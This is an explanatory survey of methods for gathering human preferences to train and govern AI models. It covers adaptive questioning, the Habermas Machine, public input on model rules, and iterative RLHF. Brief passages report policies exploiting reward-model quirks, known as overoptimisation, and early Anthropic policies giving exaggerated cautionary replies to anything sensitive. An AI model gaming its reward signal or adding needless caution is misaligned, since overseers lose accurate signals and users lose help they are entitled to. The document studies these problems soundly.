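Adaptive questioning is harder with groups, because people may not come back to answer more questions. On Polis, a website where people post short comments and vote on one another's, an organiser can't count on reaching someone again after hearing from others. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore study single-pass methods, which finish with each person before moving on to the next. These methods can still use earlier participants' answers to choose questions for later ones.

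A method is judged here by its distortion. People and replies are represented as points on a map, and people prefer replies closer to them. The best reply is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone. Distortion is the chosen reply's total distance divided by the best reply's, in the worst case the method allows.

For example, suppose replies A and B are 10 units apart. Of 100 people, 51 are almost halfway between them but slightly closer to A, and 49 are at B. A wins the vote, but people's total distance from A is about 51 × 5 + 49 × 10 = 745, while their total distance from B is about 51 × 5 = 255. The ratio is 2.9. Even with everyone's full ranking, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below 3.

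If there are m replies and each person answers at most t comparisons, the distortion of any method is at least m/t − 1. With so few questions, there is some reply that most people never compare with anything. Their answers would be the same whether that reply was very close to what they all wanted or far from it.

Ebadian and colleagues found a single-pass method whose distortion is also on the order of m/t. It starts with t + 1 replies and a small group of people, split so that the first part has one more person than the second. Each person in the first part gives a point to their favourite reply, which takes t comparisons. Those in the second part then take turns removing a point from the reply they like least among those that still have points. This leaves one reply with a point, which a new group then compares with t new replies.

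Suppose five people are choosing among three replies, and the first three people give one point to A and two to B. If the fourth person then takes a point from B and the fifth takes one from A, only B has a point left, so it survives.

What a method can achieve depends on which earlier answers it can use. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Can use other people's answers | Can use the person's own earlier answers | Lowest possible distortion | With 100 replies and 5 questions each |
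|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | m/t | 20 |
| Yes | No | Between m/t and m/t + log m | 20 to 27 |
| No | Yes | m²/t², up to a factor of log² t | 400 or somewhat more |
| No | No | m²/t | 2,000 |

Choosing a person's next question based on other people's answers helps far more than choosing it based on their own, so a questionnaire that adapts only to the person filling it in misses most of the benefit for a group. Bringing people back for more questions wouldn't improve these bounds much, because single-pass methods already reach the best known results in every row.

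The guarantees are still weak when there are many replies. With 100 replies and 5 questions each, the proof only guarantees a distortion of at most 161. The guarantee is more useful for a shortlist, since with 6 replies and 5 questions each, the distortion is at most 5.

The order of participants also matters, because early participants can eliminate replies before later participants see them. If the first group all come from one country, their tastes determine which replies everyone else can choose from, so a developer should randomise the order.

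### Choosing which pairs people label

Adaptive questioning suits preference labeling for language models because a developer can generate far more pairs of responses than people can label. The Stanford course describes a version of DPO that picks pairs with the formula above, using the language model's internal features for x. According to the course, the gains should be largest when there are fewer than 10,000 labels, the prompts are varied and there are many pairs to choose from.

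In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every pair first, then used people to correct some of the labels. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported each label. They kept the labels that the scores strongly supported and, without asking anyone, reversed those that the scores strongly contradicted. People labelled pairs that fell between these two groups, starting next to the reversed ones, where GPT-4o had probably made many mistakes.

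The researchers trained the next reward model on the human labels and the AI labels they trusted most. They repeated each human label four times in the training data so that the more numerous AI labels didn't outweigh the human ones, and they left out many doubtful pairs. They then sorted everything again and chose new pairs for people to label.

The tests used two public datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries. With human labels for 6% of the conversations, about 9,700 pairs, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of the summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

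The researchers also used the final reward model to label each full dataset, then trained a small language model on the labeled data with DPO. The table shows how often the model's responses after DPO beat its responses before DPO.

| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
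| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs explains only part of this. In a separate test that started with a weaker AI labeller, the full method raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. When it neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful pairs, it reached only 75.8%, even though people still labelled the pairs it chose. Xu and colleagues don't describe the random-pairs baseline as using either step, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of their way of choosing pairs.

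Most of the saving doesn't require several rounds of human answers. Spreading the same number of human labels over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once. Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, and the researchers recommend about two rounds.

The researchers collected no new labels and took the "human" answers from the existing datasets. To remove mistakes, they first trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those it disagreed with (25% of the conversations and 20% of the summaries). Training on the reversed labels gave better results, but the reversals also make the answers easier for a reward model to predict than those of real people, so a developer who hires labellers may save less. An AI model judged the responses in the table.

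### Questions that suit the wrong model

Some of the reversed labels may have come from people with unusual preferences rather than from careless people. Adaptive questioning can make this problem worse because it uses a model of people's preferences to choose questions, and may never choose one that would show the model is wrong.

Suppose someone wants either a quick tip or full instructions, and so accepts replies of up to 4 sentences or at least 12. A developer using the halving method asks about 9, 5, 3 and 4 sentences. The person rejects the first two and accepts the others, so the developer concludes that the limit is 4 without asking about a reply of 12 or more sentences. In the two-round version, the developer starts by asking about 5, 9 and 13 sentences, and the person accepts only 13. No single limit fits those answers, so the developer learns that the single-limit model is wrong.

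*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem using simulated people who made choices like those in the kidney studies. The software modeled each person as adding up fixed weights for a patient's features. The researchers tested two adaptive methods against random questions, using up to 50 comparisons per simulated person.

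When the simulated people instead followed if-then rules, such as favouring anyone over 50, the better adaptive method was only slightly more accurate than random questions when there were many features. With few features, both adaptive methods were about as accurate as random questions or worse. The adaptive methods also lost their advantage as people relied on more features that the software couldn't see.

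Both adaptive methods also had trouble when people's preferences changed. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, they often did no better than random questions afterwards, and sometimes worse, because they were still choosing questions based on outdated answers. With five features, the better method usually recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 comparisons.

The better adaptive method beat random questions even when people often gave inconsistent answers to close calls, as long as their underlying weights stayed the same. It had almost no advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next. Keswani and colleagues suggest counting recent answers more heavily or letting the software consider more kinds of rule, but a developer has to suspect the problem first. Real people may behave differently from these simulations.

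Adaptive questioning can change which reply wins even when all the answers are accurate. In the example with X, Y and Z, X overtakes Y in the reward model if people compare those two often enough. An adaptive method tends to choose that pair often, because the model's prediction for it is closer to even than for the other two pairs. The developer can keep this from changing the winner by giving each pair the same total weight when fitting the model.

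A developer can also set aside some of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for randomly chosen pairs. If the reward model predicts people's answers on those pairs much less accurately than expected, it is probably missing something that people care about. The random pairs also give a fairer estimate of how often people agree, since an adaptive method selects close comparisons.

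## Revising a proposal after people criticise it

A complaint can lead to a new reply, while better questions only help people choose among existing ones. When Ben and Ewa objected that reply B was too long, a writer produced reply C, which all five drivers could accept. No way of counting the votes on A and B could have selected C.

People may prefer a revised proposal because the writer made good use of their criticism, because second drafts are often better anyway, or because they like a text more once they have put some work into it. A large experiment with an AI system has separated some of these explanations.

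### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that drafts a statement for a small group with different political views and redrafts it after they criticise it. Google DeepMind built the system and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

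A typical group has five people, who never talk to one another. Each spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long. A language model reads all five and writes 16 candidate statements. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick one. The system repeats this process to give the group several statements to consider.

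People rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real votes. Each person then writes a critique of the winner, again in private. The language model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised statements. The group ranks these, then chooses between the initial winner and the revised winner. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

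DeepMind's researchers describe this as two rounds, one of opinions and one of critiques. If each vote also counts as a round, there are five, because people write an opinion, rank, write a critique, rank again and make a final choice.

This reward model also takes the person's own opinion as input, which an ordinary one does not, so it can predict that two people will rank the same statement differently.

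The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method gives least weight to the narrowest ones. Suppose nine people vote, and A beats B by seven votes to two, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four. In a three-way cycle like this, the method ignores the closest result, so A wins.

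Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule under which very similar statements don't split the vote, which is useful when one model writes all 16 candidates. Near-copies can change the winner under the Borda count, as Z did in the earlier example, where everyone ranked it just below Y. X wins that example under the Schulze method whether or not Z is included.

### An earlier system without critiques

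DeepMind's previous system did not revise its first drafts. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked people to write opinions and then rate the drafts, but not to suggest changes.

In one of their examples, the question was whether to lower speed limits. One person wanted to reduce some limits in built-up areas and enforce them better, another wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths, and a third was mostly happy with the current limits. The draft called the current limits appropriate, asked for stricter enforcement in places such as streets around schools, and proposed teaching people how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The person concerned about pollution and deaths didn't get lower limits, only the proposal on education. They could give the draft a low rating, but they had no way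 to ask for a different one.

Even so, on questions that had divided a group, every member agreed at least somewhat with a draft 40.8% of the time. People also preferred the best draft to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, although those opinions were not attempts at compromise.

The researchers sometimes left a person's opinion out of the model's input without telling anyone. On a seven-point scale, people whose opinions were left out agreed with the draft about half a point less than the others did, though they rated its quality about the same. What people write at the start therefore affects the draft, and asking them for more at that stage might improve it further.

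To choose between drafts, this system predicted a score for how much each person would agree, then combined the scores using

W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u is one person's score, and α controls how much the least satisfied people count. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. As α increases, W gets closer to the lowest score in the group. Suppose five people would score one draft 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and would all give another draft a 5. The first draft has the higher average, 5.8 to 5. When α is 2, the first draft's W falls to 3.2, while the second's stays at 5.

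Changing α made no reliable difference to how much people agreed with the chosen drafts. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the older method assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. It may also reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

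### Whether critiques improved the statement

The main test of the Habermas Machine involved three separate cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups. When people chose between the initial and revised winning statements, they preferred the revised one 68% of the time in the first cohort, 64% in the second and 66% in the third. The preference remained after the researchers adjusted for statement length.

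These figures alone don't show that the critiques helped. The revised statement always came later, and people had done extra work by then. Psychologists have found that people may value something more because they put effort into it.

Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 245 people in 50 groups. Everybody wrote critiques as before, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that had been given the critiques and one that hadn't. People judged both kinds of statement at the same stage and after the same effort, so neither lateness nor effort can explain a preference for one kind. The groups still preferred the statements that used the critiques, and this again held after adjusting for length.

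This is good evidence that the content of the critiques matters, but the critiques may not account for all of the 64% to 68%, because people in the main cohorts were comparing an older statement with a newer one. People may also like a revision partly because they recognise their own point in it. That may be a good reason for a group to endorse a statement it has to live with, but it is less useful to a developer who will apply the text to millions of other people. The developer could check for this effect by asking new people with a similar mix of opinions to compare the two versions.

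In a separate experiment with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, although they had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement that won. Nobody critiqued the human mediators' statements, so this experiment shows only that the machine writes good first drafts.

### Whether groups became less divided

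People can prefer a new statement without changing their own view. To measure changes of view, the researchers asked everyone before and after the session whether they agreed with a short position, such as "Taxes are too high". They subtracted the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 and a group that splits three to two scores 20.

This score rose by 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so one such switch for every five questions discussed would produce an average rise of eight points. In the first cohort, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

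Reading other people's opinions didn't have this effect. In another experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement fell by only half a point. But they also wrote no critiques, so we can't tell from a comparison with the main cohorts whether the group statement or the chance to criticise it increased agreement.

In the groups with human mediators, people's views converged by a similar amount on the questions where they preferred the human's statement to the machine's, even though they had written no critiques. A good first draft may therefore be enough to bring a group closer together. This analysis was exploratory and covered only the human statements that people preferred.

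After each question, the researchers asked participants whether their view had changed. Participants reported no change 60.3% of the time and moving closer to the group's opinion 30.1% of the time. Yet two-thirds of the time, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. For some of them, the statement may have put their existing view more clearly than they had.

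The results were similar among 200 people whom the researchers recruited to match the UK population. The participants met online for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

When separate groups move in the same direction, the machine itself may be causing the shift. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. However, the estimated link was positive, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

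The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a mistake may get a clear, popular statement that repeats it.

### How much weight the minority gets

A statement can win a vote by ignoring the minority. To find out whether this happened, Tessler and colleagues used software that turns text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line from a sentence that disagreed with the position to one that agreed with it, then placed every opinion and group statement along that line.

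The researchers treated each group statement as a weighted average of its members' opinions and estimated the weights. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a total weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

Suppose 0 on the line means full disagreement and 1 means full agreement, with the majority's opinions at 0.8 and the minority's at 0.2. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the group statement at 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.58, so the critiques moved the text slightly towards the minority. The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed.

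The researchers suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, so the minority objects, and the revision then incorporates those objections. If so, critiques give more influence to people who are unhappy with the draft. A developer might want this, because the majority already has the advantage in the vote. But on this measure the initial statements were already proportional, and the revision gave the minority more than its share.

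Revising a draft in response to criticism may also give people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who mildly dislikes a draft could call it unacceptable to move the next version closer to their own view. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on people being sincere, and that participants who use it repeatedly might learn to manipulate it. Nothing was at stake for the participants in these experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen when a real policy depends on the text.

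### What a single round might have achieved

Each group revised its statement only once. A developer could run more rounds, but the experiments don't show whether a third draft would be better than the second. The gains could shrink quickly once the text takes the main objections into account, or the statement could get blander each round as the machine removes whatever somebody dislikes.

The researchers also didn't test a better first round, in which people would give their opinion and also say what a group statement must include and what they would refuse to accept. For example, the person who wanted lower speed limits could have written, "I won't support anything that says the current limits are fine." The machine would then have had the most important objection before it started writing.

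A fair test would randomly assign half the groups to write opinions for five minutes and critiques of a draft for another five. The other half would spend all ten minutes on opinions and likely objections, and would see only one set of drafts. If the groups that wrote critiques endorsed their final statement more strongly, seeing a draft must have helped them say something they couldn't say, or didn't think to say, beforehand.

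Revising a proposal after people criticise it would probably help somewhat. People can say in advance which conclusions they oppose, but they can't object to a misleading sentence before it is written. They may also not realise how much they care about something until a draft leaves it out. A language model could try to predict each person's critique and revise the draft before anyone sees it, but its predictions would need to be checked against real critiques.

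Every extra round also takes people's time. According to *Habermolt* (2026), an AI mediator works quickly, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

The experiments covered groups of up to five, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a statement for a very large group might be short and bland, with almost no content. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time. People could check the text at each level. However, if one person at each table holds a view, it could be left out of every table's statement even though 100 people share it.

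### Whether endorsing a text is deliberation

Some critics object to calling this process deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation requires people to deal with one another directly. He says that disagreement and emotion help people understand what others value, and that the Habermas Machine removes both. He also notes that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect people on the other side.

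Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes a similar case and adds that the system reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. Participants don't choose the questions either. A language model generated them from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed any likely to provoke offensive comments. Extra rounds of critique wouldn't fix this, because participants can criticise only the statement, not the question.

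The system's name is also open to dispute. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They say a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as the fair result of a process even if they still disagree. They accept that people who use the machine lose body language and the chance to build relationships, and they recommend using it only as part of a larger process. Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that privacy may help people say what they really think, and that nobody yet knows whether a good proposal requires trust and empathy.

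The critics are right that the experiments don't show that people understood one another better. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A town divided over a new road may need its residents to get along afterwards, whereas a developer writing a rule for a chatbot may only need to know whether people accept it.

Another of Sætra's concerns applies to both. People may assume that an AI system is neutral and examine its statements less carefully. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg made the related point that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how it worked. This could have affected the comparison with human mediators, but it is less likely to explain why participants preferred the revised statements, since the machine wrote both versions. A process that depends on critiques will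 still work badly if people trust the draft too much to criticise it.

### Public input on the rules for AI systems

AI developers have also asked the public about the written rules their models should follow. OpenAI's rules are in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes collecting the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

These people each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, with four possible responses to each. They ranked the responses, explained their choices, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote their own, but they didn't review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model agreed with people about 80% of the time. The main disagreements were in areas such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

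OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the Spec's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

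People gave one round of answers, and both checks reused them. The checks could therefore show whether a proposed rule fitted what people had already said, but not whether they would accept the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, and that finding out for certain would mean going back to ask them.

The difference matters because a rule covers far more cases than the examples it was based on. Suppose most drivers prefer reply B because it warns about cracked glass, and a researcher proposes that the assistant should always mention risks. Ana voted for B, but she might reject that rule after seeing a warning in a recipe for toast. OpenAI's participants also judged each case separately, without weighing one principle against another. They might have changed their minds about sexual content, for example, after considering children's safety.

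In an earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people were reviewing model behaviour and "proposed rules", which leaves some doubt about how much participants saw. The later account doesn't describe a vote on such rules, and participants didn't approve the final changes.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the Collective Constitutional AI project, in which about 1,000 Americans used Polis to vote on short rules for a chatbot and could add their own for others to vote on. Anthropic combined and reworded the rules with broad support, then trained a model on the resulting document. It collected rules and votes only once, though this wasn't strictly a single round because later participants could see rules that earlier ones had written. Anthropic's published account doesn't describe a further vote on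 the finished document.

| | What people judged | Collections of human answers | Did participants judge the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Statements written for their group | Opinions, critiques and votes on both drafts | Yes |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Separate rules | One | No, only rules before editing |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Responses to prompts | One | No |

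A developer could add a second round without asking people to read a long document. Each participant could see a few proposed rules, with responses that each rule would change, and say what is wrong with the rules. The developer could then write one revision using the critiques and another without them, as in the Habermas Machine experiment, and ask people to compare the two. If an internal review later changes the wording, the developer needs to ask again, because people have endorsed only the version they saw.

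## Collecting new human preferences on each newly trained model

A newly trained model raises the same problem as an edited rule, because people have judged only the old model's responses. A developer can address this by asking people to judge the new model's responses after each round of training.

### The training loop

In each round, people compare pairs of responses from the current policy. The developer uses their choices to retrain the reward model and then the policy. The new policy generates the responses that people compare in the next round.

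*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this loop at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked and chose between two responses at every turn. About once a week for five weeks, the researchers added the new labels to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and had crowdworkers talk to the new policy. Meta also collected human labels in weekly batches for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open models.

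Nobody has to answer the same question twice in this kind of repeated round, and the labellers can be different people each time.

### Why old labels lose value

Suppose the starting policy answers the windscreen question with a quick tip 60% of the time, a short reply with one warning 39% of the time, and a full page of warnings 1% of the time. If people compare 1,000 pairs, only about 20 of the 2,000 responses are full pages. The labels show that people like a warning, so the reward model may give even higher scores to replies with more warnings. After training, the policy writes the full page half the time, but the developer has only about 20 judged examples of it. If people compare 1,000 new pairs, they will see about 1,000 full pages and can reject them.

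Anthropic had a similar problem with some early policies, which gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to people who expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers who tested for harmful behaviour had been choosing the more harmful of two responses, so their labels contained many examples of what to avoid but few of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. More labels of the same kind would not have filled this gap, so a new round of feedback may need to ask crowdworkers a different question as well as use a new model. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and they planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response instead.

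The researchers also looked for overoptimisation without collecting any new labels. They split their labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first reward model. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first scored the policy higher than the second did, which suggests that the policy was exploiting quirks of the first. This check can miss mistakes that both reward models share, because the responses in both halves came from the same models.

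Newer evidence shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators talked to the characters and judged the responses as they went. The researchers fitted a new reward model after each batch of labels and tested it on every batch. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted the annotators' choices. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

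| Newest labels used in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September reward model's accuracy was close to chance on all later batches. Adding the December labels raised accuracy on the December batch from 54.6% to 66.9% and hardly changed accuracy on the older batches. When annotators judged responses in finished conversations instead, the September model did better, but its accuracy still fell from 72.5% on its own batch to between 55.8% and 57.5% on later ones.

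The new policies may not be the only cause. Meta kept its main instructions to annotators fairly constant, but it changed some of the questions as the product developed, and annotators may have applied the instructions differently over time. A developer could test this by having annotators relabel some of the September pairs in December. If the September reward model predicts the new labels well, the responses have changed more than the annotators have.

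Even with new labels, good responses are harder to tell apart. In the Anthropic study, a reward model trained on all the labels predicted people's choices 74% of the time for responses from the starting model but only 67% of the time for responses from the latest policies. Its training data included labels for both kinds, so unfamiliar text can't explain most of the gap. Later labels may therefore be more relevant to the current policy but also noisier.

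### Measuring coverage

Researchers use the word coverage for how well the labelled responses represent what a policy might write. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, measure it for each prompt as

C = average of π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y, and μ(y | x) is the same probability for whatever produced the labelled responses. The average is over responses that the policy generates. A value of 1 means the two produce each response equally often, and higher values mean worse coverage.

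In the windscreen example, the labelled responses are 60% tips, 39% replies with one warning and 1% full pages. Suppose the trained policy writes 10% tips, 40% replies with one warning and 50% full pages. Its C is 0.1 × 0.1/0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4/0.39 + 0.5 × 0.5/0.01, which is about 25, almost all of it from the full pages. If the best policy would write 20% tips, 80% replies with one warning and no full pages, its C is only 1.7, so the old labels cover it well. A policy that writes only full pages has a C of 100, which means the old labels cover it very badly.

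A dataset has global coverage if C stays below some limit for every possible policy, and partial coverage if C stays below that limit for the best policy. The windscreen labels have good partial coverage and poor global coverage. A real policy can write so many responses that good global coverage is almost impossible. If there are a million possible responses, at least one has a probability of one in a million or less, so C is at least a million for a policy that always writes that one. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same objection to methods that need labels covering every possible response.

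### What the theory proves

According to Raheja and Pochhi, Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of pairs, need global coverage to guarantee that they reach the best policy, while reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. DPO gets no direct information about responses outside that fixed set, so it may accidentally make full pages more likely. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses during training, so the reward model can score any full pages it writes, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model also applies to them.

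However, a reward model scores these new responses, so the theorem doesn't show that a developer needs more human labels. Song and colleagues also proposed a hybrid method that runs DPO on the fixed labels and uses new, unlabeled responses only to calculate the penalty.

The comparison between fixed and refreshed labels comes from Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In their version of the loop, the current policy writes a batch of pairs, a labeller gives the preferences, and DPO updates the policy. The theory treats the best policy as a target with certain parameters. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of labels needed to get within a distance ε of those parameters is at least

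C / ε²

in the worst case if the starting policy writes every response, but only the larger of

R² / ε² and C × log(R / ε)

if each new policy writes the next batch. R limits how far the target can be from the starting policy, and C is a related measure of coverage based on features of the responses. With C at 1,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 labels for the fixed set and about 3,900 for the refreshed one. If the developer wants to halve the error, they give 400,000 and 10,000.

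Collecting new preferences after each update helps because the updated policy is closer to the target and writes more of the responses that the target would write. Labels on those responses are more informative, so the next update brings the policy closer still. The first batch still has to be large, because roughly C labels are necessary before the policy reliably improves. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may do best with large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when they want precision.

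Another version needs only two rounds, and the number of labels no longer depends on C. Half of the responses come from the current policy and half from a fixed mixture of prompts and responses, which the developer works out before training so that the labels provide information about every relevant feature. However, working out the mixture requires a calculation for every prompt, and the developer must already know which features matter.

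These results rest on strong assumptions. All preferences follow a single, fixed Bradley-Terry model, so labellers have no lasting differences and never change their minds. The policy differs from the starting model only through weights on a fixed list of features, some choice of weights gives the target exactly, and every batch is large enough. Real language models and people meet these conditions only roughly, so the formulas are more useful for understanding why refreshing might help than for planning a budget.

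Refreshing the labels also can't correct a mistake that most of the labellers share. It only brings the policy to that mistake sooner.

### An equal-budget test from 2022

Bai and colleagues ran an early test with real people and equal numbers of labels, using three sets of comparisons. The base set came from their starting model. The second set used rejection sampling, in which the starting model usually wrote 16 responses at a time and a reward model trained on the base set picked the best ones to show people. The third set, which they called online, came from policies they updated every week.

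In the researchers' first comparison, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on all three sets to one trained on the first two. This comparison was unfair because the preferred policy had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two more policies with identical settings, one using about 44,000 comparisons from the base set and the other using about 15,000 from each of the three sets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

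Extra labels can't explain this result, so it is good evidence for collecting preferences on improved responses. It is weaker evidence for the weekly loop, because only a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies. The rejection-sampled responses might explain much of the improvement, and they needed only one reward model and no retrained policy. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the researchers think their quality probably improved, so some of the benefit may have come from better labellers.

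A well-designed single round might have done nearly as well. The mixture had three sources of responses, while the base set had one. A developer could include responses from several models in the first round, including models stronger than the one in training. In the theory above, the limit for a fixed set then depends on how well those models' responses cover the target. Few stronger models were available to Anthropic in 2022, but most developers today can get responses from a model stronger than their own. This wouldn't help a developer whose own model is the strongest, and other models' responses might not include the mistakes that the new policy will make.

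### Overoptimisation over several rounds

Wolf and colleagues studied how overoptimisation changes from one round to the next, which the equal-budget test doesn't show because it compared two finished policies. They ran four rounds, with a large reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, the large model labelled them, and the researchers fitted a much smaller reward model and trained the policy against it. They could then compare the small model's scores with the large model's, which represented what people really want.

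The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by averaging log(π/π_start) over the responses it wrote. In the first round, the large model's score rose, then collapsed and fell below zero once this average passed about 200. In the fourth round, the score was still positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth regardless of what the researchers did.

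The best results came from pooling the labels from every round. By the fourth round, the pooled set had 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, so the improvement could have come from the larger dataset rather than the newer responses. The researchers also tested a training set of constant size, made by sampling some labels from each round. Training on it worked much better than the first round but worse than pooling everything, so the larger dataset explains only part of the improvement.

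Even the constant-size version doesn't compare the methods using equal numbers of labels. The fourth reward model learned from only 1,000 labels, but the developer would have paid for 4,000, and the earlier labels had already helped to produce the policies that wrote the later responses. A fairer comparison would use a single reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy, all labeled in one round.

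Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, and its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. New labels can correct a reward model without repairing a policy that has already overoptimised. Starting partway between the original model and the latest policy worked better than continuing from the latest policy, but not as well as starting from the original.

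Combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights, didn't do much better than using the latest one. Score averaging improved more with larger reward models. All the models were tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters for the policy and at most 160 million for the small reward models, so the general pattern is more informative than the exact number of rounds.

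### Fifteen versions of a chat model

Meta tested the loop on a much larger scale, with real users, in its work on social characters. Nie and colleagues report on 15 versions of the model. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025. For each release, it randomly gave some users the new version and others the existing one, then compared the two groups over seven days.

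The researchers measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much people used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight released versions produced an improvement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

Besides collecting new labels, Meta added pictures on request in version 9, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. In version 10, the characters began to send pictures without being asked, and the researchers describe this as the main reason for that version's improvement. The randomized tests show that new versions increased use, but not how much of the increase came from repeated feedback.

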